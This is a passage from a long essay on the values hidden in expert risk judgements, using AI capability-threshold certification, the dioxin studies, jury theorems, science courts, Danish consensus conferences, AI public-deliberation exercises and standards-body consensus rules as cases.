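Suppose an assessor must declare whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold, and let p be the probability that it has. A false alarm, which means declaring the threshold crossed when it hasn't been, costs F. A miss, which means failing to declare a real crossing, costs M. Correct declarations cost nothing. The expected cost of declaring the threshold crossed is then (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of declaring it not crossed is p × M. The assessor should declare it crossed when

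(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to express either of them in money or lives.

Suppose two assessors, Ana and Ben, have studied the same tests and both put the probability at 10%. Ana thinks a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. With F = 1 and M = 99, her cut-off is 1%, so she declares the threshold crossed. Ben thinks a miss would be four times as bad. With F = 1 and M = 4, his cut-off is 20%, so he declares it not crossed. They agree about what the model can do, but they issue opposite certificates because they weigh the two errors differently.

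They would have agreed if the tests had pointed to 0.5% or to 30%. Better evidence can therefore end some disputes about values by moving the probability out of the range where those values affect the decision. The harm an error does also depends on what happens after the declaration. If crossing the threshold means only that the developer adds a filter, a false alarm does little harm and the cut-off should be low. A false alarm does much more harm if it means withdrawing a model that millions of people use. So an assessor can't choose a sensible cut-off without knowing the response, even though somebody else's law or policy determines it.

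### Choices made before anyone reports a probability

Ana and Ben might take Jeffrey's advice, report their 10% and leave the declaration to others. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that this comes too late, because scientists have already taken inductive risks when they chose their methods, sorted their data and interpreted the results. Decision-makers who see only the final figure never learn of those risks. Her examples come from research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats.

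Researchers first have to choose a significance level. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms, which lead to needless regulation, but more misses, which leave people exposed. In a given experiment, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Using more animals would reduce both, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

Next, pathologists have to decide which rats have tumours. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study that later became central to dioxin regulation, and other pathologists have since re-examined its slides of rat liver. The original study found tumours in 20 of the 50 female rats on the middle dose. Douglas reports that a reading for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 found them in 27, and a reading for the paper industry in 1990 found them in nine. By 1990 pathologists had a new system for classifying liver abnormalities,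 which may partly explain the lower count. But the seven pathologists who applied it still disagreed about how to classify what they saw, and settled it by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their reading.

Douglas argues that a borderline slide forces a choice, and that a pathologist who can foresee the consequences of each error ought to consider them. None of this proves that any pathologist was thinking about regulation. Hiding which rats had received which dose would normally remove the problem by spreading errors evenly across the groups, but it couldn't here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

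Finally, scientists have to interpret the counts. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of tumours. Some scientists concluded that small doses are harmless, especially as nearly all the tumours at higher doses appeared in livers that dioxin had already poisoned. Others replied that a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal one extra cancer per hundred animals, a rate that would matter greatly in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe dose permitted about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't.

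Douglas gives values only an indirect role. Scientists may use them in deciding how much evidence to demand, but never as evidence, so wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. Values have no role where error is very unlikely or would affect nobody outside the field.

### Where the costs should come from

Reporting probabilities is still useful, even if it doesn't remove value judgements. If Ana and Ben both published their 10%, everyone could see that they agreed about the model. Someone would still have to turn the 10% into a yes or a no, and the figure would still depend on choices like those in the dioxin studies.

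Rudner's own remedy was disclosure. He thought scientists would become more objective by stating precisely which value judgements they had made and which they might have made instead. If Ben published his ratio of four along with his 10%, a reader who shared Ana's view could work out that Ben should have made the opposite decision about the certificate. Pathologists could publish two totals, one that counts the doubtful slides as tumours and one that doesn't. But disclosure doesn't explain why Ben's ratio should bind anybody else, and specialists can't disclose a choice they make from habit without noticing.

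A legislature, or a body answerable to it, could instead set the ratio. If it chose 99, Ana and Ben would both have to declare the threshold crossed, and neither would need to defend the ratio as a matter of expertise. This partly answers Estlund's question about what makes the expert boss. No legislature can foresee every borderline slide, however. It can give general instructions, such as to count doubtful cases as tumours, but such caution accumulates. Analysts who double an estimate for safety at each of three steps end up with a figure eight times too high, and a 1% cut-off then adds more caution. They would usually do better to give their best estimate at each step and apply the ratio once, at the end. The dispute over small doses of dioxin suggests that there isn't always a single best estimate. When there isn't, analysts could report the result under each assumption.

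The most workable arrangement probably combines all three remedies. A democratic body would set the ratio, and the assessors would publish their probability and the earlier choices that affected it most. The legislators would still need specialists to tell them what a false alarm or a miss would involve.

### When a crowd beats an expert

The seven pathologists treated a factual question as something to vote on. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when voting improves the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his theorem in modern terms. It covers a choice between two answers, one of which is correct whatever the voters think. Each judge has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the number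 of judges grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

For 101 judges who are each right with probability p, one adds up the chances that exactly 51, 52 and so on up to all 101 of them are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k), for k = 51 to 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of 101. If each judge is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. That beats a single expert who is right 80% of the time, and about 70 such judges would match her. But if each judge is right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure.

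Under the theorem, a few experts can still beat a much larger group of lay people. Three independent experts who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time, more often than the 101 judges. Adding less competent members to a committee can make it more or less accurate, depending on whether the larger size makes up for the lower average competence. Lay people may also be right less than half the time about a specialised question. For example, a common misconception might easily lead most of them to misjudge whether a model could guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure.

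A secret ballot stops judges from copying one another, but it doesn't make them independent, because judges who have read the same report tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose all 101 rely on one test report, which points towards the truth three times in four. When it does, each judge is right 60% of the time, and when it misleads, each is right 40% of the time. Each judge is still right 55% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only about 74% of the time, less often than the single expert. Even a million judges could not get above 75%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general result of this kind, in which large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. Broadly, a huge crowd can be right at most as often as its shared evidence points the right way.

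Experts can share errors too. If the three who are each right 80% of the time all faithfully follow a method that gets one question in five wrong, their unanimous verdict is no more reliable than one expert's. The seven pathologists used the same new classification system, so voting could even out their individual slips but not correct a fault in the system. Lay people may likewise rely on the same newspaper or rumour. A group whose members draw on different sources is more likely to catch such errors. It also has more to gain from discussion, which gives each member more information but makes their judgements more alike.

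Voting on certificates is also a problem when the voters weigh errors differently. Suppose that all 101 assessors put the probability at 10%, but 60 of them share Ben's ratio and 41 share Ana's. They will vote 60 to 41 that the threshold has not been crossed, and outsiders will probably take this for a majority opinion about the model. Condorcet's theorem also treats all errors as equally bad. When Ana declares a threshold crossed at 10%, she expects to be wrong nine times in ten and thinks that is worthwhile. A panel would do better to combine its members' probabilities and then apply one agreed ratio. The theorem can't justify a vote on the ratio itself unless there is a correct ratio, which many philosophers would deny.

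### Citizens choose aims, experts choose means

If there is no correct ratio of false alarms to misses, somebody has to choose one. The philosopher Thomas Christiano addresses who should make such choices in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012). According to Ivanković's *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (2015), Christiano wants citizens to choose society's basic aims, including the trade-offs between them, while experts help politicians and officials work out how to achieve those aims. How many false alarms to accept for each miss avoided is a trade-off between aims, so on this view citizens should decide it.

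Christiano limits the citizens' role mainly because people with full-time jobs don't have time to master economics or law as well. Citizens mostly choose between packages of aims that parties and associations have prepared, and experts may rule out aims that conflict with scientific findings. Christiano (2019) adds in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* that acting on other people's knowledge is not irrational, since people routinely rely on doctors and mechanics whose reasoning they couldn't repeat.

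Citizens also need a way to know whether the experts are pursuing the aims citizens chose. Christiano relies on chains of overlapping understanding, in which an economist explains a policy to an analyst, the analyst explains it to a politician or journalist, and they explain it to the public. Each person needs to understand only their neighbour in the chain. This makes expert knowledge more accessible, but qualifications can disappear at every link, as Collins and Evans noticed when scientists learn of a dispute second-hand. For example, the public could well hear Ben's "10%, if a miss is four times as bad" as "safe".

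A critical 2017 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians observes that Christiano limits what voters may decide but not what the government may do. Voters would therefore have no direct say over the means a powerful government uses. Douglas's rats illustrate a different problem, that choosing the means involves choosing between aims. Party manifestos don't cover how to classify a doubtful liver slide. Somebody has to translate a general aim, such as putting public health first, into a laboratory rule, and that person has considerable power over the result.

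Asking citizens directly wouldn't entirely solve this. Ivanković stresses framing effects, in which people answer the same question differently when it is reworded. Citizens asked how many false alarms they would tolerate to prevent one miss may imply a different ratio from citizens asked how many misses they would tolerate to prevent one false alarm. He therefore wants theories of democracy to treat the people who design such choices as experts too.

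### Holding experts to account

In *Expert Review*, Hardoš (2014) compares experts with judges who review legislation. Both apply a standard that doesn't depend on the vote, and he thinks a democracy can accept this from experts if it oversees their reliability and transparency rather than the substance of their findings. When findings contain value judgements, this oversight is adequate only if experts are transparent about those values too. It also requires outsiders to judge the reliability of experts whose work they may not understand.

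In *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, Holst and Molander consider four common objections to giving experts political authority: nobody can say for certain who the experts are; political decisions always involve moral questions, on which nobody is an expert; experts are biased and make mistakes; and outsiders can't tell whether experts are acting on knowledge or self-interest. They think all four point to real difficulties but none is decisive.

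They reply that there is still a boundary between experts and non-experts, even if it is blurred. Outsiders can look at how well someone argues, whether other experts agree, how good the person's record is and what interests are at stake. Each clue has weaknesses. Judging a record may itself take expertise, and an expert with an interest in the answer may still be right. Agreement means little unless the experts reached it independently, as the arithmetic of the three experts also implies.

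Holst and Molander's answer on morals uses the example of regulating a toxin. They say it is partly a question of value which effects count as harm and how many studies are enough, citing Rudner on the number of studies. Once these questions are settled, measuring the effects is largely technical. This seems right for much of the work, though the borderline slides show that questions of value can return after the measuring has begun. Holst and Molander also allow for modest moral expertise, since a person with training in moral argument and time to think may reason better than someone with neither. Such a person could explain to a legislature what a ratio of 99 would commit it to, but it wouldn't follow that she should pick the ratio.

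Holst and Molander accept that bias, error and self-interest are serious problems among experts. They conclude that experts need supervision, not that lay people are as likely to be right, and they propose three sets of mechanisms. The first governs conduct. Experts should use scientific methods where these exist, publish their background material and step aside when they have a stake in the result, and those with bad records should not get further appointments. The second exposes experts' judgements to review, first by fellow specialists and then by other disciplines, officials, informed stakeholders, legislators and the public. Reviewers should press experts to defend their main assumptions and to say what they don't know. The third concerns how experts work. Because people tend to look for arguments that support what they already think, Holst and Molander prefer teams with varied training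 and outlooks to reports by a single author.

Each of these has drawbacks. Non-experts may examine an expert's argument less carefully because they assume the expert is right, and experts may deliberate less well in public. Competent, honest experts can also disagree, so outsiders need a way to tell such disagreement from bias. Ana and Ben could help by publishing their probabilities and ratios, which would show that they differ only about how bad a miss would be.

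To see whether their proposals were realistic, Holst and Molander compared them with the European Commission's rules on expert advice. The Commission already told its experts to cite their evidence and report remaining uncertainty, and told its departments to look beyond their usual contacts. But in its documents it treated differences of nationality, interest and scientific approach as equally valuable, whereas Holst and Molander would give priority to differences that improve the reasoning. They also found little recognition in the documents that openness and the quality of advice can conflict. They looked only at the written rules and warn that the Commission's practice may be better or worse.

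## Institutions designed to join experts and citizens, and their trials

Written rules such as the Commission's do not specify what happens when experts and citizens meet. Since the 1960s, reformers have designed several institutions to bring the two groups together, and governments, universities and companies have tried some of these designs. They differ mainly in who takes part, who may challenge whom, who can rule out a claim and who makes the final decision.

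### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as the science court. He distrusted the usual scientific advisory committee because its members often arrived with their minds made up and answered to nobody. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) explains that he wanted to separate the factual part of a decision from its moral and political parts, keep the people judging a factual dispute apart from those arguing it, and publish the results. In 1975, he added cross-examination and a standing group of scientific judges.

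President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force chaired by Kantrowitz, which published a detailed plan for a science court in 1976. Interested groups would apply to argue each side, much as contractors bid for work. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields who had no part in the dispute. Before the hearing, the two sides would list the relevant facts they both accepted. They would then cross-examine each other about the rest in a hearing that citizens could watch, with a neutral referee in charge. The judges would rule on the disputed claims where they could, and say which ones nobody could yet settle. Banks (1980) points out in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* that their report would have no legal standing. The officials who had convened the court would therefore still make the decision.

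About 250 people came to discuss the plan at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, and 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial by the following January. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Ford, and his administration had other priorities.

Critics had already called the plan naive. The physicists Earl Callen and Barry Casper argued that nobody could cleanly separate facts from values, and Casper added that even choosing the questions for the court involved political judgement. Richard Talbott saw a contradiction in the choice of judges, since a scientist who knew enough to follow a dispute would probably already have firm views on it. Others feared that the public would treat the court's findings as more certain than they were, and some compared the court to the one that tried Galileo.

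In *The Science Court*, Allan Mazur (1993), a sociologist who sat on the task force, drew on his experience to dismiss the first objection as a red herring. He argued that people could ask whether chemicals leaking from Love Canal, a waste dump in New York State, had made the neighbours ill, without first deciding what to do for them. He granted that all inquiry involves some values, but thought they did no harm if every side shared them or if they were too subtle to affect a practical decision.

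This is more persuasive about asking the question than about answering it. Someone still has to decide how many extra cases of illness would show that the chemicals were to blame, and residents and chemical companies usually disagree about that. The pathologists disagreed about the dioxin slides even though their question was also purely factual.

Mazur's evidence came from small trials at universities. In Syracuse he refereed the opening stages of one about the fields around high-voltage power lines. Two scientists who thought the fields were dangerous, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, wrote down their factual claims. Scientists on the other side replied that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino revised the list, and their opponents generally found it much better. The leading scientists on the two sides had testified at the same regulatory hearings but had never discussed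 their disagreements directly. Kantrowitz ran similar hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth, on Love Canal and missile defence.

In these trials the experts disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected, and nobody could settle any of the remaining disagreements, usually for lack of data. Mazur concluded that the court didn't need judges, because they would only report that the answer was unknown. He would have kept the referee and published two lists, one of agreed facts and one of disputed facts.

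The trials are good evidence that opposing experts can write such lists. But supporters of the idea ran them, much like college seminars, and no decision depended on the outcome. A company with a product at stake might behave differently. Dropping the judges also means nobody can rule out a claim, so an advocate could refuse to concede and keep a claim on the disputed list for as long as that was useful.

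### The Minnesota power line

The science court came closest to a full trial in Minnesota, where two power cooperatives wanted to run a 400-kilovolt line from North Dakota across eight Minnesota counties. Farmers didn't want the towers in their fields and feared for their health. *Chronology of Power Line Controversy* (Helland, 1978), prepared for the state legislature, lists 44 public meetings and hearings on the line in 1975 and 1976. It also shows that state officials chose the line's corridor three days before the cooperatives applied for a certificate of need.

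Governor Rudy Perpich took up the dispute in January 1977, and a mediator's first session that March ended in deadlock. Perpich then proposed a science court on health and safety. On 30 September the state's supreme court ruled unanimously for the cooperatives. On 19 November the opponents' representatives accepted a science court without insisting that construction stop. The cooperatives rejected it on 30 November but had changed their minds by 19 December. On 20 December the opponents decided not to support a science court unless construction stopped. When the governor's office held a meeting on 17 January to begin choosing people to manage the two cases, the opponents stayed away. State troopers arrested fourteen protesters along the route that day.

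In *Farmers Topple Towers* (Tripp, 1980), one of the protesting farmers blames the cooperatives for refusing to pause. Helland shows that each side turned the court down at least once, but Tripp's account helps explain why the farmers lost interest. The court would have had no legal power, and the farmers would have had to stop protesting while it sat. The builders would have kept working and put up the line before the judges reported. The farmers also wanted an inquiry into more than health. According to the magazine *Rain*, more than 6,500 people gathered in the spring of 1978 to demand that the court also consider whether the state needed the power. The court never sat, and the cooperatives finished the line. By 1980 protesters had brought down thirteen towers.

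A list of agreed facts might still have helped. Tripp cited research by Marino, whose dispute in Syracuse was about alternating current, as evidence of harm, but the Minnesota line carried direct current. Rain, which sided with the farmers, reported that direct-current lines did not have the same electric-field problem but might be dangerous for another reason. A referee could have asked both sides which studies applied to this line. Under Kantrowitz's rules, however, a referee could not have considered whether the line was needed, because that wasn't a scientific question.

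Mazur noticed in his own trials that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part and the winning side had to be prodded. The cooperatives fit this pattern, since they had just won in court when they refused. The farmers' case suggests that even the losing side may walk away if the hearing can't change anything in time. Kantrowitz replied to critics that Minnesota proved nothing about the science court because nobody had held one. His point is fair but limited, because an institution that needs both sides' consent has to be able to get it. Banks concluded that a science court could be useful on narrow regulatory questions only while the dispute was still among scientists, but governors seldom hear about a dispute until it has reached the public.

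### Danish consensus conferences

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, held its first consensus conference in 1987. The Board advertised for volunteers and picked a varied panel of citizens with no special knowledge of the subject and no stake in it. According to *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a panel has 12 to 16 members, who spend two weekends preparing and then question witnesses at a public conference. The members try to reach agreement through discussion instead of deciding by majority vote.

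The panel writes the questions, and the Board then looks for experts with differing views to answer them. The citizens cross-examine the experts and write a report. According to the Board's own description, republished by the Co-Intelligence Institute, the experts may correct factual errors in the report on the last day but have no influence over the attitudes it expresses. The report then goes to parliament, which decides what to do. The pipe engineers should treat their two residents in much the same way, correcting factual errors but not controlling the opinions the residents express.

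One conference, in May 2003, was about a technical method for putting a price on environmental goods. Economists who advise governments often price things like clean water or quiet streets so that officials can compare the benefits of protecting them with the costs. According to Participedia, an online archive of public participation, the 14 panel members had to say how economists could set such prices in an acceptable way.

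These prices depend on choices that few people outside economics see. An economist may ask households what they would pay for a cleaner lake and add up the answers, but richer households can afford to pay more, so their wishes count for more. The economist must also choose a discount rate, which reduces the value of benefits that arrive later, and that choice alone could decide whether a project to protect the lake passes or fails. A benefit worth 100 kroner in 50 years counts as about 14 kroner today at a rate of 4% a year, and about 61 kroner at 1%.

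In *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) found that the economists did badly when the citizens pressed them to justify the values and methods they shared as a profession. Blok thinks this was largely because the economists had not reflected on their own values. He suggests that such events might also be called "expert dissent conferences", because they reveal how many different commitments experts have.

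Blok's single case study doesn't show that the citizens judged the economists correctly, but it does supply something missing from Mazur's trials. The economists could have agreed on a long list of facts without noticing what they were taking for granted. Mazur thought that values shared by every side could safely stay in the factual statements. In Copenhagen the economists were all, in a sense, on one side, and it took people from outside their profession to object.

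It is harder to say what the conferences changed. After the first one, on gene technology, parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a research programme. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, it adopted a policy against irradiating any food except dried spices. Both decisions look like successes for the citizens, but legislators might have made them anyway, and we can't observe what Denmark would have done without its Board of Technology.

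The Danish Board of Technology seldom asked its panels about numerical limits. Its *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995) lists the topics of a September 1995 conference as the treatment's risks, costs and ethics, and whether Denmark should allow it. A conference that June came closer to the work of a standards committee. Participedia's *Consensus Conference on Chemical Substances in Food and the Environment* (2020) records that 14 citizens met for four days and evaluated the existing regulations, though this meant reviewing limits others had set rather than setting new ones.

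Fourteen volunteers can't represent a country, and whoever writes the briefing papers and invites the experts can steer them. Defenders reply that the panel only gives advice, and that 14 informed citizens are better than none. Most technical advisory bodies have no citizen members. The panel also writes its own questions, so an organiser who wanted to avoid a subject would have to do so openly. These replies seem good for a panel that only advises, but they would be weaker if its report were binding.

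The conferences also needed a host that wanted their advice. The Danish government dissolved the Board in 2011, after it had held more than 20 conferences, and a foundation took over its name. *A New Spin on Research Translation* describes a consensus conference in Boston, on measuring chemicals in people's bodies, that had no such host. The organisers spent roughly $75,000, mostly on facilitators, staff and payments to the panel, and then had to find officials who would listen, because the United States had no established way to deliver a lay panel's findings to policy makers. They worried that citizens who doubted anyone was listening would be less willing to take part again.

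### Analysis and deliberation in turn

Kantrowitz wanted scientists to finish their work before politics began, and the Danes had citizens question work that scientists had largely done. In 1996 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended involving both scientists and citizens from the start. Its report *Understanding Risk* dealt with how agencies describe a danger to the people who must decide what to do about it. Agencies usually treated this as summarising the finished science clearly, but the council's committee objected that a clear summary is no use if the scientists have studied the wrong question.

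It therefore proposed alternating analysis and deliberation. Scientists, officials and the people affected first discuss what they need to know. Scientists study those questions, everyone discusses the results, and the scientists may then study something else that the discussion raised. Anyone with a stake may question the choice of problem, the assumptions and the meaning of the findings. Scientists still use their ordinary methods to decide which factual claims are sound, and the agency keeps its legal power to decide.

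The procedure, applied to the Minnesota power line, would have begun by asking the farmers what they wanted to know. They would have asked whether the state needed the line, and officials could have studied that question before choosing a corridor.

A negotiation over American drinking water in 1992 and 1993 had worked in roughly this way. Chlorine kills germs in water, but it also reacts with plant matter to form by-products that may cause cancer, so a stricter limit on the by-products can lead to more infections. The Environmental Protection Agency brought together water suppliers, health officials, environmental groups and others to negotiate a rule. They found that they knew too little to settle the matter, so they agreed to lower the limit for one family of by-products from 100 to 80 micrograms per litre as a first step, and to have data collected from large suppliers before anyone set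 a second limit. The agency adopted the limit of 80 in 1998.

This is one of the few cases in which non-specialists helped set a numerical safety limit. However, most of them represented organisations and were supported by staff and advisers, and none were chosen by lot.

Under the council's model, deliberation could go on indefinitely. Each round of discussion can produce a new demand for analysis, and a company that profits from delay can afford more rounds than a farmers' group can. To address this, the committee said agencies should match the effort to the decision, with little deliberation on routine matters, and plan from the outset how to end the process. This gives agencies a good deal of discretion, which an official could use to end the discussion and avoid an awkward question.

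In 2008 the council reviewed a much larger body of research on public participation in environmental decisions. It concluded that participation, when agencies do it well, improves both the quality of decisions and their legitimacy. But the published cases probably overrepresent agencies that were already willing to listen, because agencies that expect participation to fail are less likely to try it or to spend money on it.

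### Two later proposals

The advisory body that Collins and Evans proposed after their dispute with Jasanoff and Wynne has a much narrower task. They describe it in *Why Democracies Need Science* (2017) as a committee of natural and social scientists, whom they call owls because owls can look in both directions. The committee would report only what the relevant specialists currently agree on and how strongly they agree. It wouldn't recommend a policy or judge whether the specialists were right. Governments could ignore a consensus, but they would have to do so openly.

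Collins and Evans's main example is Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa resisted giving the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV. He said scientists disagreed about whether it was safe, and some did. Collins and Evans argue that the real dispute was over by then, and that their committee would have said so. Mbeki could still have refused to supply the drug, for example because of its cost, but he could not have cited scientific disagreement as his reason.

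In this design citizens take part only through their government, specialists rule claims out by reaching agreement, and the committee decides who counts as a specialist. But specialists who agree may share a mistake or a value. The economists in Copenhagen agreed with one another, and a committee that only recorded this would have reported a strong consensus. Collins and Evans could reply that a minister facing a deadline has nothing better to go on than what specialists think, and that the social scientists are there partly to notice how an agreement came about. They also leave politicians free to reject the consensus. This reply works well where the consensus is strong and the people denying it have an interest in doing so. But specialists still disagree about how much AI helps someone who wants to build a biological weapon, so the committee would have to report a weak consensus, and politicians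 would have to decide without much guidance.

In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk revises Kantrowitz's science court by replacing his judges with a jury of ordinary citizens. Experts with opposing views still testify and question one another. She also gives up his attempt to remove values from the proceedings, and she particularly wants the jury to hear about the experts' assumptions, their uncertainties and the standard of proof they use. An elected government would still be responsible for any law that followed.

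Pamuk's court would be useful for exposing a hidden discount rate, but it would be dangerous to have it discuss whether smoking causes cancer, because an adversarial hearing gives both sides a similar amount of time whatever the evidence, much as Post's "neutral" newspaper does. Condorcet's theorem is no help if most of the jurors share a misconception. The reply is that jurors decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on, given the consequences of a mistake, rather than settle the science, and specialists have no special authority on that question. Cross-examination also lets jurors hear who funded a study. Much depends on who chooses the cases and the witnesses. Pamuk's court would probably work best after something like the owls had reported, so that jurors heard only the disputes that specialists still regarded as open, but both institutions remain proposals.

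### Public deliberations about AI

AI companies began to experiment with public deliberation in 2023. Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. OpenAI paid outside teams to design ways of collecting public views. Meta held what it called Community Forums, and Google DeepMind ran discussions with selected groups about how its models should behave.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale, the Democracy Levels framework, for measuring how much power a company or government gives up in such exercises. The scale is modeled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

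| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing: the authority decides alone |
| L1 | Gives advice, which the authority interprets as it likes |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance |
| L3 | Produces a binding decision, provided that it is feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a stated condition occurs, and binds |
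| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

On this scale, Anthropic's exercise reached L1. Anthropic staff merged and reworded the public's principles and trained a research model on them, and the company later used one clause in training a model that it released. Ovadya and colleagues say the exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set rules beforehand for accepting and rejecting principles. They also place Meta's Community Forums at L1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, but only L1 when it advises on policy. Its designers never meant its members to represent the public.

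OpenAI's later efforts have not clearly moved up the scale. In August 2025 it published a survey that asked about 1,000 people in several countries how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its own written rules and changed some of the rules where the two differed. The company chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on.

The scale measures how much power is transferred, but not how important the decision is or how well the participants understand it. Binding rulings on single posts may matter less than advice on whether to release a model. Ovadya and colleagues therefore add a separate assessment of matters such as whether participants are representative and well informed and whether the authority can bind itself. They warn that moving up the levels with a poor process can bind an organisation to a bad decision.

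An exercise can also end up lower on the scale than promised. In 2019 France drew 150 citizens by lot for a convention on climate policy. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without a filter", which would have been close to L2, but the convention reached only L1. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, recounts that the citizens made 149 proposals over seven sessions, and that the government's 2021 law weakened several of the main ones.

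The French government had also set the convention's target in advance. It asked the citizens how to fairly cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030. This reverses the division of labour Christiano recommends. Some participants felt the experts were steering them. They might have felt this less if they had been choosing the target, because nobody could claim to know better than they did what it should be.

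None of these AI exercises asked the public to set a technical threshold. Participants discussed how a chatbot should talk, what it should refuse and whose values it should reflect. A company can usually accept any answer to these questions without delaying a product. The host also chooses the question and can stop at any time, so the exercises are evidence of how citizens handle questions that a company is comfortable asking. They show that ordinary people will give up their time for the subject and can produce principles that engineers can use, but they are poor evidence of whether a company would obey a panel that told it to withhold a model.

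Ovadya and colleagues mention safety thresholds for releasing a model as something companies might open to democratic decision-making. They think the moral case for sharing power is stronger when a decision affects outsiders, when those people can't easily avoid the effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort of consulting them. A threshold for help with biological weapons clearly meets all three conditions.

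A citizens' panel, instead of a legislature, could decide how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, expressed as a ratio. At L1 the company would take note of the ratio. At L2 it would have to use the ratio or veto it under rules published before the panel met. At L3 it could set the ratio aside only by showing that it was infeasible. If the company's own engineers judged feasibility, they could turn a disagreement about acceptable risk back into a technical objection that the citizens would be unable to answer.

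## Case histories from standards bodies

When a company rejects a ratio from a citizens' panel as infeasible, it turns an argument about risk into one about engineering. Members of standards committees have long done this to one another, and their organisations have rules about which objections a committee must address and when it may move on. Several well-documented disputes show how well those rules work when someone has money or a secret to protect.

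### Rules for deciding which objections count

Under the ISO and IEC definition of consensus, continuing opposition blocks a standard only if it comes from an important part of the interests concerned and is about a substantial issue. The chair usually has to decide what counts as "important" and "substantial". ISO then puts its drafts to a vote of national bodies. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it.

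The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits the organisations that write US standards, has more detailed rules about who takes part. Anyone directly and materially affected by a standard may participate, without having to join the organisation or pay an unreasonable fee. The voters must represent a balance of interests, such as producers, users and the general public. For safety standards, ANSI's usual test is that no single interest holds more than a third of the seats. The committee must consider each objection, try to resolve it, and tell the objector what it decided and why. An objector who is still dissatisfied can appeal.

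These rules come close to what Pettit wants, since they give objectors reasons, a hearing and a reviewer. But ANSI's own appeal panels check whether a committee followed its procedures and don't rule on technical merits. A panel could grant a new hearing to the resident who thinks the pressure limit is too low, but it could not change the limit itself.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that let computers exchange data over the internet. It has no members, and anyone may join its mailing lists. Its motto, which the engineer David Clark coined in 1992, rejects "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains what rough consensus is supposed to mean. Resnick recommends that a chair ask whether anyone can't live with option A, and why, because asking whether everyone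 is happy with A draws objections from everyone who would have preferred option B. Some objectors then admit that they merely like B better, but if others describe a real defect in A, the group has to answer them.

A group can answer an objection without giving in to it. Resnick imagines an engineer who complains that protocol X is clumsy and protocol Y is elegant. The group agrees with her, but its members have already written a lot of code that resembles X, and they don't want to risk an untested design. Even if she remains unconvinced, the chair can declare rough consensus, because the group has understood her objection and decided that fixing the defect isn't worth the risk.

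The number of people on each side does not determine whether there is consensus. In another of Resnick's examples, a hundred people approve a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. There is no consensus, because nobody has answered the warning. In his most extreme example, an engineer loses an argument about an algorithm and gets a hundred people, mostly colleagues and some of them from sales and marketing, to send messages supporting him. If the chair asks each of them for new information and none replies, the chair may go ahead with five people in favour and a hundred against.

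Resnick distrusts agreement almost as much as voting. Objectors sometimes give up because they are tired. Two factions may each drop an objection to the other's proposal, leaving the standard with two unsolved problems when it might have had one. Chairs at IETF meetings often ask people to hum for or against an idea, partly because nobody can count hums. Chairs can use the hum to decide where to begin the discussion, though Resnick complains that many have come to treat it as a vote.

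Resnick's account was disputed. When the IETF's leadership asked for comments on a draft, Hardie (2013) recommended against publishing it but urged him to keep working on the ideas. The IETF published the document as a set of principles that changed none of its procedures.

Rough consensus gives the chair a lot of power because she uses her own technical judgement to decide whether the group has really answered an objection. Anyone can appeal, but whoever hears the appeal has to make the same kind of judgement. The method also works best when the people weighing a defect are the ones who will be affected by it. Resnick's engineers will write the clumsy code themselves, but a committee that decides a stronger pipe isn't worth the money is weighing other people's safety, and it could answer every technical objection without asking those people.

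### The steel industry's recruits

The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, publishes the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments adopt the code as law with little or no change, and insurers, inspectors and testing laboratories rely on it too. In 1980 the code allowed electricians to run wires through steel tubing, known as conduit. A manufacturer of plastic conduit asked the association to allow its product as well. One of the association's expert panels agreed, which left the decision to a simple majority at the annual meeting.

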